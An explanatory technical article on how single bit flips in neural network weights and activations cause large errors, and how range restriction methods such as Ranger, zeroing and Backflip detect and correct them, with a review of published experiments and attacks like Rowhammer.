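# Clipping and Range Restriction of Neural Network Weights and Activations Against Bit Flips

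## How one flipped bit becomes a huge value

Range restriction protects neural networks against faults in memory and processors. Before a network goes into use, engineers set limits, called clipping thresholds or bounds, on the numbers inside it. While the network runs, a check treats any number outside these bounds as the result of a fault. The check may replace the number with the nearest bound (saturation) or with 0 (zeroing), and some schemes try to rebuild the lost value. Engineers set most bounds by profiling, which means running the fault-free model on sample data and recording the values that each part of it normally produces.

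A computer stores every number as a row of ones and zeros, and a bit flip changes one of them, either by accident or through deliberate tampering. The effect is usually small, but a flip in the wrong position can turn 0.5 into a number 39 digits long, and one such number is often enough to ruin the network's output. Range restriction works well because the most harmful flips tend to be the easiest to detect. It is less effective against harmful flips that are harder to detect.

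### What each bit does

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input numbers by weights, which are set during training, and adds up the products, usually with a constant called a bias. It then passes each sum through a simple function. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Many image classifiers use a function called ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, however large they are. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

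Most networks hold these numbers in a floating-point format, which works like scientific notation. A number has a sign bit *s*, an exponent field *e* and a mantissa *m* (the digits after the leading 1), and its value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − bias) × 1.*m*

where "bias" is a constant of the format and has nothing to do with the biases of a layer. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits, 23 mantissa bits and a bias of 127. BF16 keeps the same exponent field and cuts the mantissa to 7 bits, so an exponent flip does the same thing in both. FP16 has only 5 exponent bits, with a bias of 15, and 10 mantissa bits.

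The exponent bits of FP32 and BF16 have place values of 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the bit with place value *k* adds *k* to the exponent or subtracts *k* from it, which multiplies or divides the number by 2ᵏ. For the top exponent bit, that factor is 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For example, 0.5 is 2⁻¹, and its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits changes the field to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

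Values from 1 up to 2 have the exponent field 01111111. The flip turns this into all ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number"). Exactly 1 becomes infinity, and every other value in the interval becomes NaN. Every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so a check only for values above the bound misses NaN. To catch it, the code can test whether the value lies within the bounds and replace it if the test fails.

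If a number's magnitude is 2 or more, its top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping that bit shrinks the number to almost zero. Few weights are that large. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) found that more than 99.9% of the parameters in a network that labels the pixels of road scenes were below 2 in magnitude. The most sensitive were scaling parameters that are usually close to 1, where flipping the top exponent bit can produce infinity or NaN.

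The other bits do far less. These are the results of single flips in 0.01 when BF16 stores it:

| Bit that flips | 0.01 becomes about |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 |
| Exponent, place value 128 (top) | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent, 64 | 5.4 × 10⁻²² |
| Exponent, 32 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Exponent, 16 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Exponent, 8 | 0.00004 |
| Exponent, 4 | 0.16 |
| Exponent, 2 | 0.04 |
| Exponent, 1 | 0.02 |
| Mantissa, top bit | 0.014 |

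Nine of these ten results are plausible weights, and the other is far too large. The four exponent bits below the top one are already 1 in this number, so flipping any of them shrinks it. In a smaller weight, some of these bits can be 0, and flipping one of those makes the weight larger. For example, 0.005 has a 0 in the exponent bit worth 8, and flipping that bit makes it 1.28. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that errors peaked at that bit in a layer where 97% of the parameters had a 0 there.

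*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for the remaining bits. A single mantissa flip changes a number by at most half its size. A sign flip causes an error of twice the original value but leaves the magnitude unchanged, so bounds symmetric around 0 can never catch it.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) counted the harmful flips in five small image classifiers, defining a flip as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. All the harmful flips changed a 0 to a 1. In most of the models they studied, about half of all parameters had a bit that was harmful to flip. The share was only about half because a huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0.

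Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 has a smaller effect in FP16, where the bit's place value is 16 and the flip multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This turns 0.5 into 32,768 and 0.01 into about 655. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, a range check would miss a faulty activation of 655 in the first layer but catch it in the last. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari et al., 2017) reports that AlexNet's normal activations ran from about −692 to 663 in the first layer and from −5.5 to 15.8 in the last.

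A format is dangerous when its range extends far beyond the values that the network uses. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats (formats in which the binary point never moves), one with 21 bits for the whole-number part and the other with 5. A fault in the thirtieth bit changed the classifier's answer 26.65% of the time in the first format and 0.22% of the time in the second.

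### INT8: a large change that stays in range

INT8 removes nearly all of that spare room. It stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale factor shared across the layer to recover a real value. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) sets the scale by dividing the largest weight in the layer by 127. If the largest weight is 0.5, adding 1 to the stored integer increases the real value by about 0.0039.

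The integer +3 then stands for about 0.012, and memory stores it as 00000011. In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, the first bit counts as −128 and the other bits have positive values. If the first bit flips, the byte becomes 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125, and the weight changes from about 0.012 to about −0.49.

The new value is 40 times the size of the original, with the opposite sign, but it is still inside the layer's normal range of −0.5 to 0.5, so a bound at the layer maximum does not correct it. The bound also misses almost any other flip in the byte, because only one code, −128, represents a value outside the range (−0.504). A flip that leaves the value within its bounds is an in-range flip.

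Random flips of this kind are fairly harmless. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an INT8 version of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When they searched for the most damaging bits instead, flipping 13 of the 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 labels. Quantized weights (weights in a small-integer format like this one) therefore protect well against random flips but poorly against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

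A flipped weight causes a larger output error when it multiplies a large activation, because the error is the change in the weight times the activation. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traced some rare collapses of OPT-125M, a small language model, to weights that all multiplied the same input channel. That channel reached about 6, while its neighbours stayed within roughly ±0.2. With the scale used above, flipping the first bit shifts a weight by 0.504, which would move the output by about 3 on the outlier channel and by at most about 0.1 on a neighbour.

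An INT8 network also contains numbers wider than 8 bits. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested one with 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases, and after quantization only the biases remained sensitive to bit flips. The running sums usually have 32 bits too. If the scale factor is a floating-point number, a flip in its top exponent bit rescales every weight in the layer.

### How one value takes over a network

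A toy network shows what a huge value does next. It has two inputs, 1 and 0.5, a first layer with two activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and a second layer that scores two labels, A and B:

- *h*₁ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6
- *h*₂ = 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7
- A = 0.2 × *h*₁ + 0.9 × *h*₂ = 0.75
- B = 0.6 × *h*₁ + 0.1 × *h*₂ = 0.43

The network outputs label A. If the top exponent bit of the first weight, 0.5, then flips, *h*₁ becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, score A about 3.4 × 10³⁷ and score B about 1.0 × 10³⁸, so the output changes to B. *h*₂ no longer affects either score, because FP32 keeps only about seven significant digits and 0.7 is far too small to change them. B now scores higher only because its weight on *h*₁ is larger, and the same will happen for practically every input whose first number is positive.

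The error also spreads across neurons. A fully connected layer feeds each activation to every neuron of the next layer, so one huge value becomes many. A few more multiplications can push these values past the format's largest finite number, to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN.

Suppose profiling had shown that *h*₁ never exceeds 1. A check that saturates at 1 gives A = 0.83 and B = 0.67, while a check that zeroes out-of-range values gives A = 0.63 and B = 0.07. Both restore the correct label, although neither recovers the true value of 0.6. Range restriction relies on the assumption that networks tolerate moderate errors, so making an error moderate is often enough. The bound does have to be reasonably tight. Saturating at 10 gives A = 2.63 and B = 6.07, so the network picks B again. In this network, saturation restores the correct label only if the bound is below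 1.4.

Li and colleagues compared faulty activations with each layer's normal range in an FP16 AlexNet. Of the erroneous values that changed the network's final answer, 80% lay outside the range, compared with 9.67% of those that did not. A range check would have missed the other 20% of harmful values because they fell within the normal range.

### Accidents, attacks and the place of the fault

A soft error is a random, temporary bit flip. Radiation is the classic cause, but electrical noise and heat can also cause soft errors. They are rare on any one chip but routine across a large fleet, where permanent defects add to the faults. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, about once every 18 hours. Those errors were easy to notice because they stopped the job. Silent data corruption (SDC), in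 which a fault changes the output without raising an error, is harder to deal with. The SDC rate is the share of faults that cause silent data corruption.

An SDC rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a changed output, and Li and colleagues use four definitions. The strictest common one counts any change in the top label. Another counts a change only if the new top label was outside the original top five, which is an easy test to pass when a classifier has only ten labels. Li and colleagues also found that about 84% of datapath faults in the convolutional layers of an FP16 AlexNet disappeared before the last layer, because ReLU or pooling (a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values) discarded the faulty number.

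For memory faults, researchers more often report accuracy at a given bit error rate, the probability that a stored bit flips. Ko and colleagues found that ResNet-50, an image classifier, kept its accuracy up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and was useless in most runs by 10⁻⁷. The language model Llama-3.1-8B was already degraded at 10⁻¹⁰. Ko and colleagues suggest that the transformer architecture amplifies errors. It may well do so, but part of the gap is due to model size. At 10⁻⁹ in BF16, fewer than one bit flips on average across the 26 million weights of ResNet-50, while about 130 flip across the 8 billion weights of the Llama model. Which bits flip matters even more than how many. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, errors in sign and mantissa bits had little effect below a rate of 10⁻⁵, while errors in exponent bits could break the model at 10⁻¹².

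In a bit-flip attack, someone deliberately flips chosen bits in a model's stored weights to wreck or steer its output. The best-known technique is Rowhammer, which exploits how DRAM, a computer's main memory, stores each bit as a small electrical charge. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly speeds up the leakage in the rows beside it, and some cells there lose their bit before the next refresh. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine.

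Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) brought the attack to the memory of a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*. With the card's error-correcting code (ECC) switched off, a single flip in the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight made five image classifiers lose between 56% and 80% of their accuracy. ECC stores extra bits that let memory repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Switching it on was a sufficient defense for about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced double and triple flips on ECC-protected cards in *GPUThor*, and by August OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, was warning its security contacts that the attack can overwhelm ECC.

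How well a bound protects a model depends on whether the bit flips are accidental or deliberate. Accidental flips hit bits at random, and those that seriously harm a floating-point model have usually hit a high exponent bit and produced a value outside any sensible bound. An attacker who knows the bounds can look for flips that keep values within them.

The effect of a flip also depends on where it occurs. A flip in a stored weight affects every input that uses the weight until the model is reloaded. A flip in a computed value, such as an intermediate sum, affects only one run. Li and colleagues describe a case between these two, in which accelerator chips keep values in small buffers for reuse, so one flip in a buffer can affect many calculations within a short time.

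A bound on activations can detect faults in both stored weights and computed values, because a huge weight normally produces a huge activation, but a bound on stored weights cannot detect a fault in a computed value, which leaves the weights correct. Published results for one type of fault do not always apply to the other. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) assume that ECC or parity protects memory and inject faults only into computed values, so their results provide little direct evidence about corrupted weights.

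### From spike detection to language models

This line of work began in 2017, when Li and colleagues proposed a detector for accelerator chips that flags any activation outside its layer's profiled range, with a 10% margin. It caught about 92% of the faults that would have changed the answer, but it could not correct them. In 2019, Hong and colleagues tried bounded activation functions as a defence against Rowhammer, and Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, in *FT-ClipAct*, zeroed oversized activations to tolerate faults in weight memory. Rakin's attack, published the same year, showed how much damage in-range flips could do. In 2020, Jingtao Li, working with Rakin and others, responded with weight reconstruction, which limits the effect of a flip on quantized weights. Ranger, which Chen and colleagues published at a conference in 2021, turned the 2017 detector into a corrector that needs no second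 run. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the 2017 paper, lists Ranger and FT-ClipAct among the work that study influenced. More recent research has turned to language models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) traces errors through the stages of their inference, and *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) measures how well reasoning and coding models perform as the bit error rate rises.

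The table sets out which faults a bound can detect, assuming that it sits at the limits of the layer's normal range.

| Format and fault | Bound on weights | Bound on activations |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 or BF16, stored weight, top exponent bit 0 to 1 | Yes, if the check also rejects NaN | Usually; no if ReLU or a zero input hides the fault |
| FP32 or BF16, computed value, top exponent bit 0 to 1 | No | Yes, if a check follows the fault and also rejects NaN |
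| FP16, stored weight, top exponent bit 0 to 1 | Nearly always | Often; less so in layers with a wide normal range |
| FP16, computed value, top exponent bit 0 to 1 | No | Only if the result exceeds the layer's range |
| Any of these, sign or mantissa bit | Rarely | Rarely |
| INT8, stored weight, any bit | No, except for the code −128 | Only if the shift pushes a sum past its bound |
| INT8 network, high bit of a 32-bit bias | Only if the bound covers biases | Often, if the check reads the 32-bit sum |
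| INT8 network, high bit of a 32-bit sum | No | Often, if the check reads the 32-bit sum |

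## Bounding activations: where the checks go and what replaces an out-of-range value

The simplest way to bound activations is to use an activation function with an upper limit, which restricts huge values without a separate check. ReLU has no upper limit, but Tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid function keeps its output between 0 and 1. ReLU6, defined as min(max(0, *x*), 6), is ReLU with a ceiling of 6. Its designers wanted it to suit low-precision arithmetic on mobile devices, and its usefulness against bit flips is a side effect. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) explains mathematically why bounded functions help. The error stays below a constant after Tanh or a sigmoid, but grows with the size of the fault after ReLU.

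### Swapping the activation function

Before trying any defence, Hong and colleagues measured how vulnerable 19 image classifiers were to bit flips. In the eight smallest, which read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and tested each damaged model on the full validation set. This would have taken about 942 days for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, so they ran fewer tests on the larger models. For those trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 labels, they sampled 20,000 parameters, flipped only the top exponent bit and tested on a tenth of the images.

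In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, meaning they had at least one harmful bit. The share was 99% in the other model, a digit classifier with PReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through. Plain ReLU still lets about half of the errors through, and a ceiling on activations should limit many of those.

Hong and colleagues then replaced ReLU in two trained ImageNet models without retraining them. They tried ReLU6 and a version of ReLU that saturates at each layer's largest activation on validation data.

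| Model | Activation function | Accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | ReLU with profiled ceiling | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | ReLU with profiled ceiling | 64.3% | 12.1% |

In VGG16, ReLU6 lowered accuracy by 26 points and protected only about half a percentage point more of the parameters than the profiled ceiling did. Many normal activations in a network trained without ReLU6 are larger than 6, so the cap changes them even when no bit has flipped. Training with the bounded function from the start avoids most of this loss. A small digit classifier trained with ReLU6 reached 98.2% accuracy with 1.4% of its parameters vulnerable, and one trained with Tanh reached 97.3% with 2.3% vulnerable. Changing the activation function does not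 protect the last layer, because its scores go directly to the softmax function (which turns scores into probabilities).

Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, also changed the order of the layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of values called a feature map. Most networks then normalize the feature maps, rescaling them to a standard mean and spread, and apply the activation function last. Cavagnero and colleagues put ReLU6 directly after the convolution, so that it clips a huge value before normalization can spread the error. During training, they injected faults using patterns from earlier neutron-beam experiments and chip simulations rather than single bit flips. In these patterns, one fault corrupts a whole line or block of a feature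 map.

These faults reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by more than 15 points on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ReLU6 alone recovered about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. Training with faults added very little until the layer order was also changed, and the full combination recovered about 12 and 9 points. Fault-free accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely changed, from 69.53% to 69.48%. This is a good result for anyone about to train a network, but it doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

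Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared ReLU with the sigmoid and the hard sigmoid in their road-scene network. The hard sigmoid approximates the sigmoid with three straight lines and needs less computation. On average, a single injected bit flip changed the labels of 4.2% of pixels with ReLU, 2.6% with the sigmoid and 2.3% with the hard sigmoid. The networks with the two bounded functions needed 1,000 passes through the training data instead of 200 and were slightly less accurate. On the embedded chip, the network ran at 22.7 frames per second with ReLU and 19.8 with the hard sigmoid, but only 0.59 with the sigmoid, because the chip's accelerator cannot compute that function.

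Their results also show where bounded functions do not help. In the sigmoid network, flips of the top exponent bit still changed 17.9% of pixels on average. Nearly all of this damage came from the 14.5% of parameters with magnitudes between 1 and 2, where the flip produces infinity or NaN, because the sigmoid of NaN is still NaN. The sigmoid also did not protect the last layer, where flipping the top exponent bit of one bias changed 70% of pixels, compared with 34% with ReLU.

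A bounded function limits only the values that pass through it, so a value corrupted afterwards stays unrestricted until it reaches the next bounded function. When Chen and colleagues tested switching to Tanh against faults in computed values, the switch removed about 32% of silent data corruptions on average. Models that already used Tanh gained nothing from the switch and still failed under these faults.

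### Where Ranger puts its checks

Ranger, the method of Chen and colleagues, leaves the activation functions as they are and adds saturation around them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Profile the model on a random 20% of the training data to find the smallest and largest output of each activation function. Functions such as Tanh need no profiling, because their limits are part of their definition.
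2. Go through the network's operations from first to last. At each activation function, saturate the output at the bounds recorded for it.
3. If the next operation is max pooling, average pooling or reshaping (which rearranges values without changing them), saturate its output at the same bounds.
4. If the next operation is concatenation, which joins the outputs of two activation functions, use the smaller of their lower bounds and the larger of their upper bounds.

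Steps 3 and 4 don't clip correct values that were within the bound beforehand, because none of these operations can produce a value outside the range of its inputs. Max pooling returns one of its inputs, and average pooling returns a value between the smallest and the largest. Convolutions and fully connected layers add up many products, so their outputs can fall outside the range of their inputs. In Ranger, the check on the next activation function covers those outputs.

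An example from Chen and colleagues shows why step 3 matters. A network fragment has a ReLU bounded at 10, followed by max pooling, a convolution whose filters each copy their input, and a second ReLU bounded at 1,000. The first ReLU outputs 1 and 2, so max pooling gives 2. Without a fault, every output of the fragment is 2.

Suppose a fault adds 1,024 to the pooled value after the first check has run. The convolution copies the resulting 1,026 into every one of its feature maps, and the second check cuts each copy to 1,000, which is still 500 times too large. With step 3 in place, a check directly after the pooling cuts 1,026 to 10, so every output becomes 10. The outputs are still wrong, but a network is much more likely to tolerate them.

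The published pseudocode extends the checks only one operation past each activation function, so if reshaping follows pooling, the reshaped values are not checked. The accompanying text, however, refers to all the operations that follow an activation function. When implementing the method, it is safer to carry the bound forward until the next layer that computes new sums.

Ranger adds little to an INT8 network that runs entirely on integers, because each layer already saturates at its calibrated range. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that Ranger's bounds were the same as the ends of that range in 91% of activation layers.

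### How well Ranger corrected faults

Chen and colleagues tested eight networks. Six were classifiers, ranging from the digit reader LeNet to VGG16 and ResNet-18, and two predicted steering angles from road images: Nvidia's Dave and a model from Comma.ai. For each network, they picked 10 inputs that it handled correctly. They report injecting 5,000 flips per network, or 3,000 for the three ImageNet models, although they later give the figure as 3,000 per input. Each flip hit a random bit in the output of a random operation. For classifiers, they counted a changed label as silent data corruption. For the steering models, they used four thresholds for the deviation in angle, from 15 to 120 degrees.

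| Networks and faults | SDC rate without Ranger | SDC rate with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, one flip | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering model, one flip | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Dave steering model, one flip | 20.42% | 7.35% |
| LeNet and ResNet-18, 2 to 5 flips | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Both steering models, 2 to 5 flips | 58.38% | 6.97% |

The flips in the last two rows hit independent values. Extra flips made little difference to the protected classifiers, which makes sense because a check cuts back every out-of-range value it meets. The steering models got worse as the number of flips rose. Each repaired value leaves a small error, which can shift the number a steering model outputs but makes a classifier wrong only if another label overtakes the right one.

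Ranger is less effective on Dave, which predicts steering angles. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's last step, an arctangent that outputs the angle in radians and turns small errors into large ones. After they retrained the model to output degrees, the share of faults that moved the steering angle by more than 120 degrees fell from 4.0% to 2.2% with Ranger in place. The benefit of range restriction evidently can depend on a design choice unrelated to the bounds.

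The figures look better than some users should expect, partly because the injections left out the last layer, where Chen and colleagues had found that bounds do not work. If a fault gives the wrong label a huge score, that score is still the highest after it is reduced to the bound, unless the correct label's score is also at the bound. They suggest computing the last layer twice, which adds little computation because the layer accounts for only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16.

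The main tests also used 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which cannot represent infinity or NaN, so they did not cover the hardest floating-point cases. A further test with 16-bit fixed point gave similar results, with the SDC rate falling from 15.11% to 0.93%. The tests assumed ECC-protected memory, so they included no corrupted weights. Corrupted weights cause a different pattern of errors, which affects the choice of repair.

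### How often harmful faults leave the range

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) put range checks in the same places as Ranger in FP32 versions of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They took the bounds from 143,000 ImageNet training images and first confirmed that no test image triggered a check without a fault. They then flipped one random bit per image, either in a stored weight or in a layer's output, and recorded whether any check was triggered and whether the predicted label changed.

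The precision of such a detector is the share of its alarms that accompany a wrong label, and its recall is the share of wrong labels that set off an alarm. Both figures exclude runs that produced infinity or NaN.

| Network | Weight faults: precision | Weight faults: recall | Computed values: precision | Computed values: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
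| VGG-16 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| AlexNet | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.913 | 0.994 |

Geissler and colleagues found that almost every harmful fault produced a value outside the bounds, whereas Li and colleagues found a recall of only 80% in AlexNet. The most likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues used FP16, in which flipping the top exponent bit enlarges a value far less than in FP32. The recall that Geissler and colleagues measured should carry over to BF16, which has the same exponent field as FP32, but there is no good reason to expect it in FP16.

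The lower precision for computed values matters little, because the extra alarms came from real faults that didn't change the label. Activations are larger and more varied than weights, so flips in several bits can push them out of range. In AlexNet, the top exponent bit caused 99.5% of the label changes from weight faults but only about a quarter of those from faults in computed values.

### Five ways to replace the value

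Geissler and colleagues compared five rules for replacing a value that fails a check. In the table, *L* and *U* are the lower and upper bounds, *x* is the activation and *f* is the feature map that contains it. The last column shows what each rule returns for 1,026, the faulty value from the pooling example, with bounds of 0 and 10. The correct value was 2.

| Rule | If *x* > *U* | If *x* < *L* | 1,026 becomes |
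|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation (Ranger) | *U* | *L* | 10 |
| Zeroing (Clipper) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaling (FmapRescale) | *L* + (*x* − min *f*)(*U* − *L*) / (max *f* − min *f*) | *L* | 10, if it is the largest value in the map |
| Undoing the likely flip (Backflip) | *U* up to 2*U*; 2 from there to 2⁶⁴*U*; 0 above that | *L* | 2 |
| Averaging (FmapAvg) | Mean of the healthy feature maps at that position | The same mean | Depends on the other maps |

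Rescaling is meant to preserve the differences between several out-of-range values, whereas saturation replaces them all with the same number. The largest value in the map always becomes *U*, so rescaling has the same effect as saturation on a lone outlier. If the map contains one value of 10³⁸ and another of 15, the second ends up close to 0.

Backflip estimates the original value from the size of the faulty one. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a number by 2¹²⁸, while flipping any other exponent bit multiplies it by at most 2⁶⁴. A value above 2⁶⁴*U* must therefore come from a flip of the top bit, which means the original was below 2, and the rule conservatively replaces it with 0. A value between 2*U* and 2⁶⁴*U* could come from a top-bit flip in a very small number or from a lower exponent-bit flip in a number already above 2, and the rule replaces it with 2. A value between *U*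 and 2*U* was probably large to begin with, so it becomes *U*. In the table, the replacement for 1,026 is exactly right only by luck. These limits apply only to formats with eight exponent bits. In FP16, flipping the second-highest exponent bit multiplies a number by at most 2⁸, so the upper limit would have to be 2⁸*U*.

Different filters often respond to similar features, so averaging patches a damaged feature map with the position-by-position mean of the maps that have no out-of-range values. If every map has one, it uses 0.

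In the repair experiment, Geissler and colleagues flipped either one or ten bits per image, only in sign and exponent bits. With ten flips and no protection, at least 50% of labels changed when the flips were in weights, and at least 32% changed when they were in computed values.

- **Weight faults:** Zeroing, Backflip and averaging all brought the SDC rate down to about 1% or less. Rescaling did less well, and saturation was much weaker still, particularly in VGG-16 and AlexNet.
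- **Faults in computed values:** Zeroing and Backflip brought the rate below 0.5%. Saturation was also very effective, except in AlexNet. Averaging fell behind with ten flips, and rescaling did worst.

The difference probably comes from how much of a feature map each fault corrupts. A fault in a computed value corrupts one number in one feature map, and the network easily tolerates a single number at the upper bound. A corrupted weight belongs to a filter that the network applies across the whole image, so most of a feature map can go out of range at once. Saturation sets all those values to the highest value the layer ever produces, as if the filter had detected its feature everywhere. Zeroing them effectively removes the filter. Networks tolerate that well, and engineers often delete filters on purpose to make a model smaller.

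Geissler and colleagues also checked whether the remaining errors were the dangerous ones, using traffic-camera images of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. They counted an error as critical if the network moved a road user into a less vulnerable group, for example by mistaking a pedestrian for background. Critical errors fell roughly in proportion to all errors. Under weight faults, the most frequent critical error was confusion between a pedestrian and a car, and zeroing or Backflip prevented more than 99% of these errors.

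### Is zeroing safe?

Chen and colleagues tried zeroing out-of-range values in VGG16, found that 3 of 5 inputs gave wrong outputs, and concluded that zeroing is too drastic. But Hoang and colleagues zeroed oversized activations in FT-ClipAct and greatly improved accuracy under weight faults. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) found that zeroing worked better than saturation in two convolutional object detectors.

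Five inputs is a tiny sample, and the experiment may not have tested fault correction. Chen and colleagues describe the loss as a loss in the original model's accuracy. Elsewhere they report that exactly 5 of 50,000 validation images produced out-of-bounds activations in VGG16 with no fault present. They do not state that these are the same five inputs, but the matching number suggests they may be. If so, the experiment measured the effect of zeroing correct activations that happened to be larger than any in the profiling data. Saturation would reduce such a value only slightly, say from 10.3 to 10, while zeroing removes one of the strongest signals in the network.

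On this reading, the two findings are compatible. Geissler and colleagues ensured that their test images caused no false alarms, so zeroing never removed a healthy value. Hoang and colleagues did zero some healthy values, because they tuned their thresholds to lie below the profiled maximum, and their networks still benefited overall. However, those were small networks on CIFAR-10, and the tuning searched for thresholds at which the benefit of zeroing faulty values outweighed the harm of zeroing healthy ones.

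A comparison on road scenes also points towards zeroing. Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, proposed ReLUMax, in which each activation function stores the largest value it produced in training and later zeroes anything above it. They injected corrupted stripes and blocks into a network that labels every pixel, and counted a fault as critical if it changed at least 1% of the pixels or made a whole class appear or vanish. On computer-generated street scenes, 19.2% of faults were critical without protection, 12.2% with ReLU6 and 5.3% with ReLUMax. On real street scenes from Cityscapes, the figures were 23.1%, 23.1% and 13.0%. ReLU6 and ReLUMax differ in their bounds as well as in how they replace out-of-range values, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from zeroing.

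Zeroing is the better choice when stored weights are exposed and the profiling data covers what the network will meet in use. Saturation is more cautious if ECC protects the weights or unusual inputs are likely. Backflip seems a sensible compromise for FP32 and BF16. It changes values just above the bound only slightly, which is where most false alarms should fall, and removes very large ones. It did about as well as zeroing in tests by Geissler and colleagues, but has been tested much less than the two simpler rules. The best choice can also depend on the architecture. In Lite-DETR, a transformer-based object detector, Syed and colleagues got their best results by zeroing after activation functions and saturating after linear layers.

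### Infinity and NaN

Infinity is easy to catch because it is larger than any upper bound. NaN fails every ordered comparison, so the rule "replace *x* if it is above *U* or below *L*, otherwise keep it" keeps NaN. The rule "keep *x* if it lies between *L* and *U*, otherwise replace it" replaces it. The two rules treat every ordinary number identically, and both appear in the literature. The following table applies the published formulas literally.

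| Rule as published | +∞ becomes | NaN becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation, Geissler and colleagues | *U* | NaN |
| Zeroing, Geissler and colleagues | 0 | NaN |
| Zeroing, Hoang and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Zeroing, Syed and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaling | NaN | NaN |
| Backflip | 0 | NaN |
| Averaging | Mean of healthy maps | NaN |

Syed and colleagues list infinity and NaN as a separate case in their formula, which is the clearest way to handle them. Rescaling makes matters worse because it divides infinity by infinity, which produces a new NaN. Zeroing also fails if the code multiplies activations by a mask of ones and zeros, because infinity times 0 and NaN times 0 are both NaN. The code has to select the replacement value instead of multiplying.

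Geissler and colleagues counted every run in which any layer produced infinity or NaN as a detected uncorrectable error, and assumed the system would stop, rerun the input or switch to a backup. With ten weight faults, range restriction cut the share of such runs in ResNet-50 from 15% to 0.2%, but the share stayed at 22% in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet. The count may overstate the problem, because it includes runs in which a check removed the infinity one step later. Rerunning the input helps only if the fault was in a computed value, not in a stored weight.

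Most implementations of saturation call a ready-made clamp function, and these functions handle NaN differently. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.clamp* defines the result as min(max(*x*, lower), upper) and does not mention NaN. Gimelshein's *make clamp_min/max use minimum/maximum kernels* changed the function so that a NaN in either the input or the bounds produces NaN. Previously, only a NaN in the input did. On Apple's graphics processors, the function turned NaN into an ordinary number until PyTorch's later *Fix torch.clamp in MPS to handle NaN correctly* made it return NaN. Preserving NaN helps programmers find bugs, but range restriction needs NaN to be replaced.

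Other tools handle NaN differently. Triton-Ascend's *triton.language.clamp*, part of a language for writing fast accelerator code, has an option to pass NaN through, which is off by default. According to the PyTorch forum thread *ReLU turns nan into zeros*, early versions of PyTorch's ReLU returned 0 for NaN and later ones return NaN, so an upgrade can remove protection users were unaware of.

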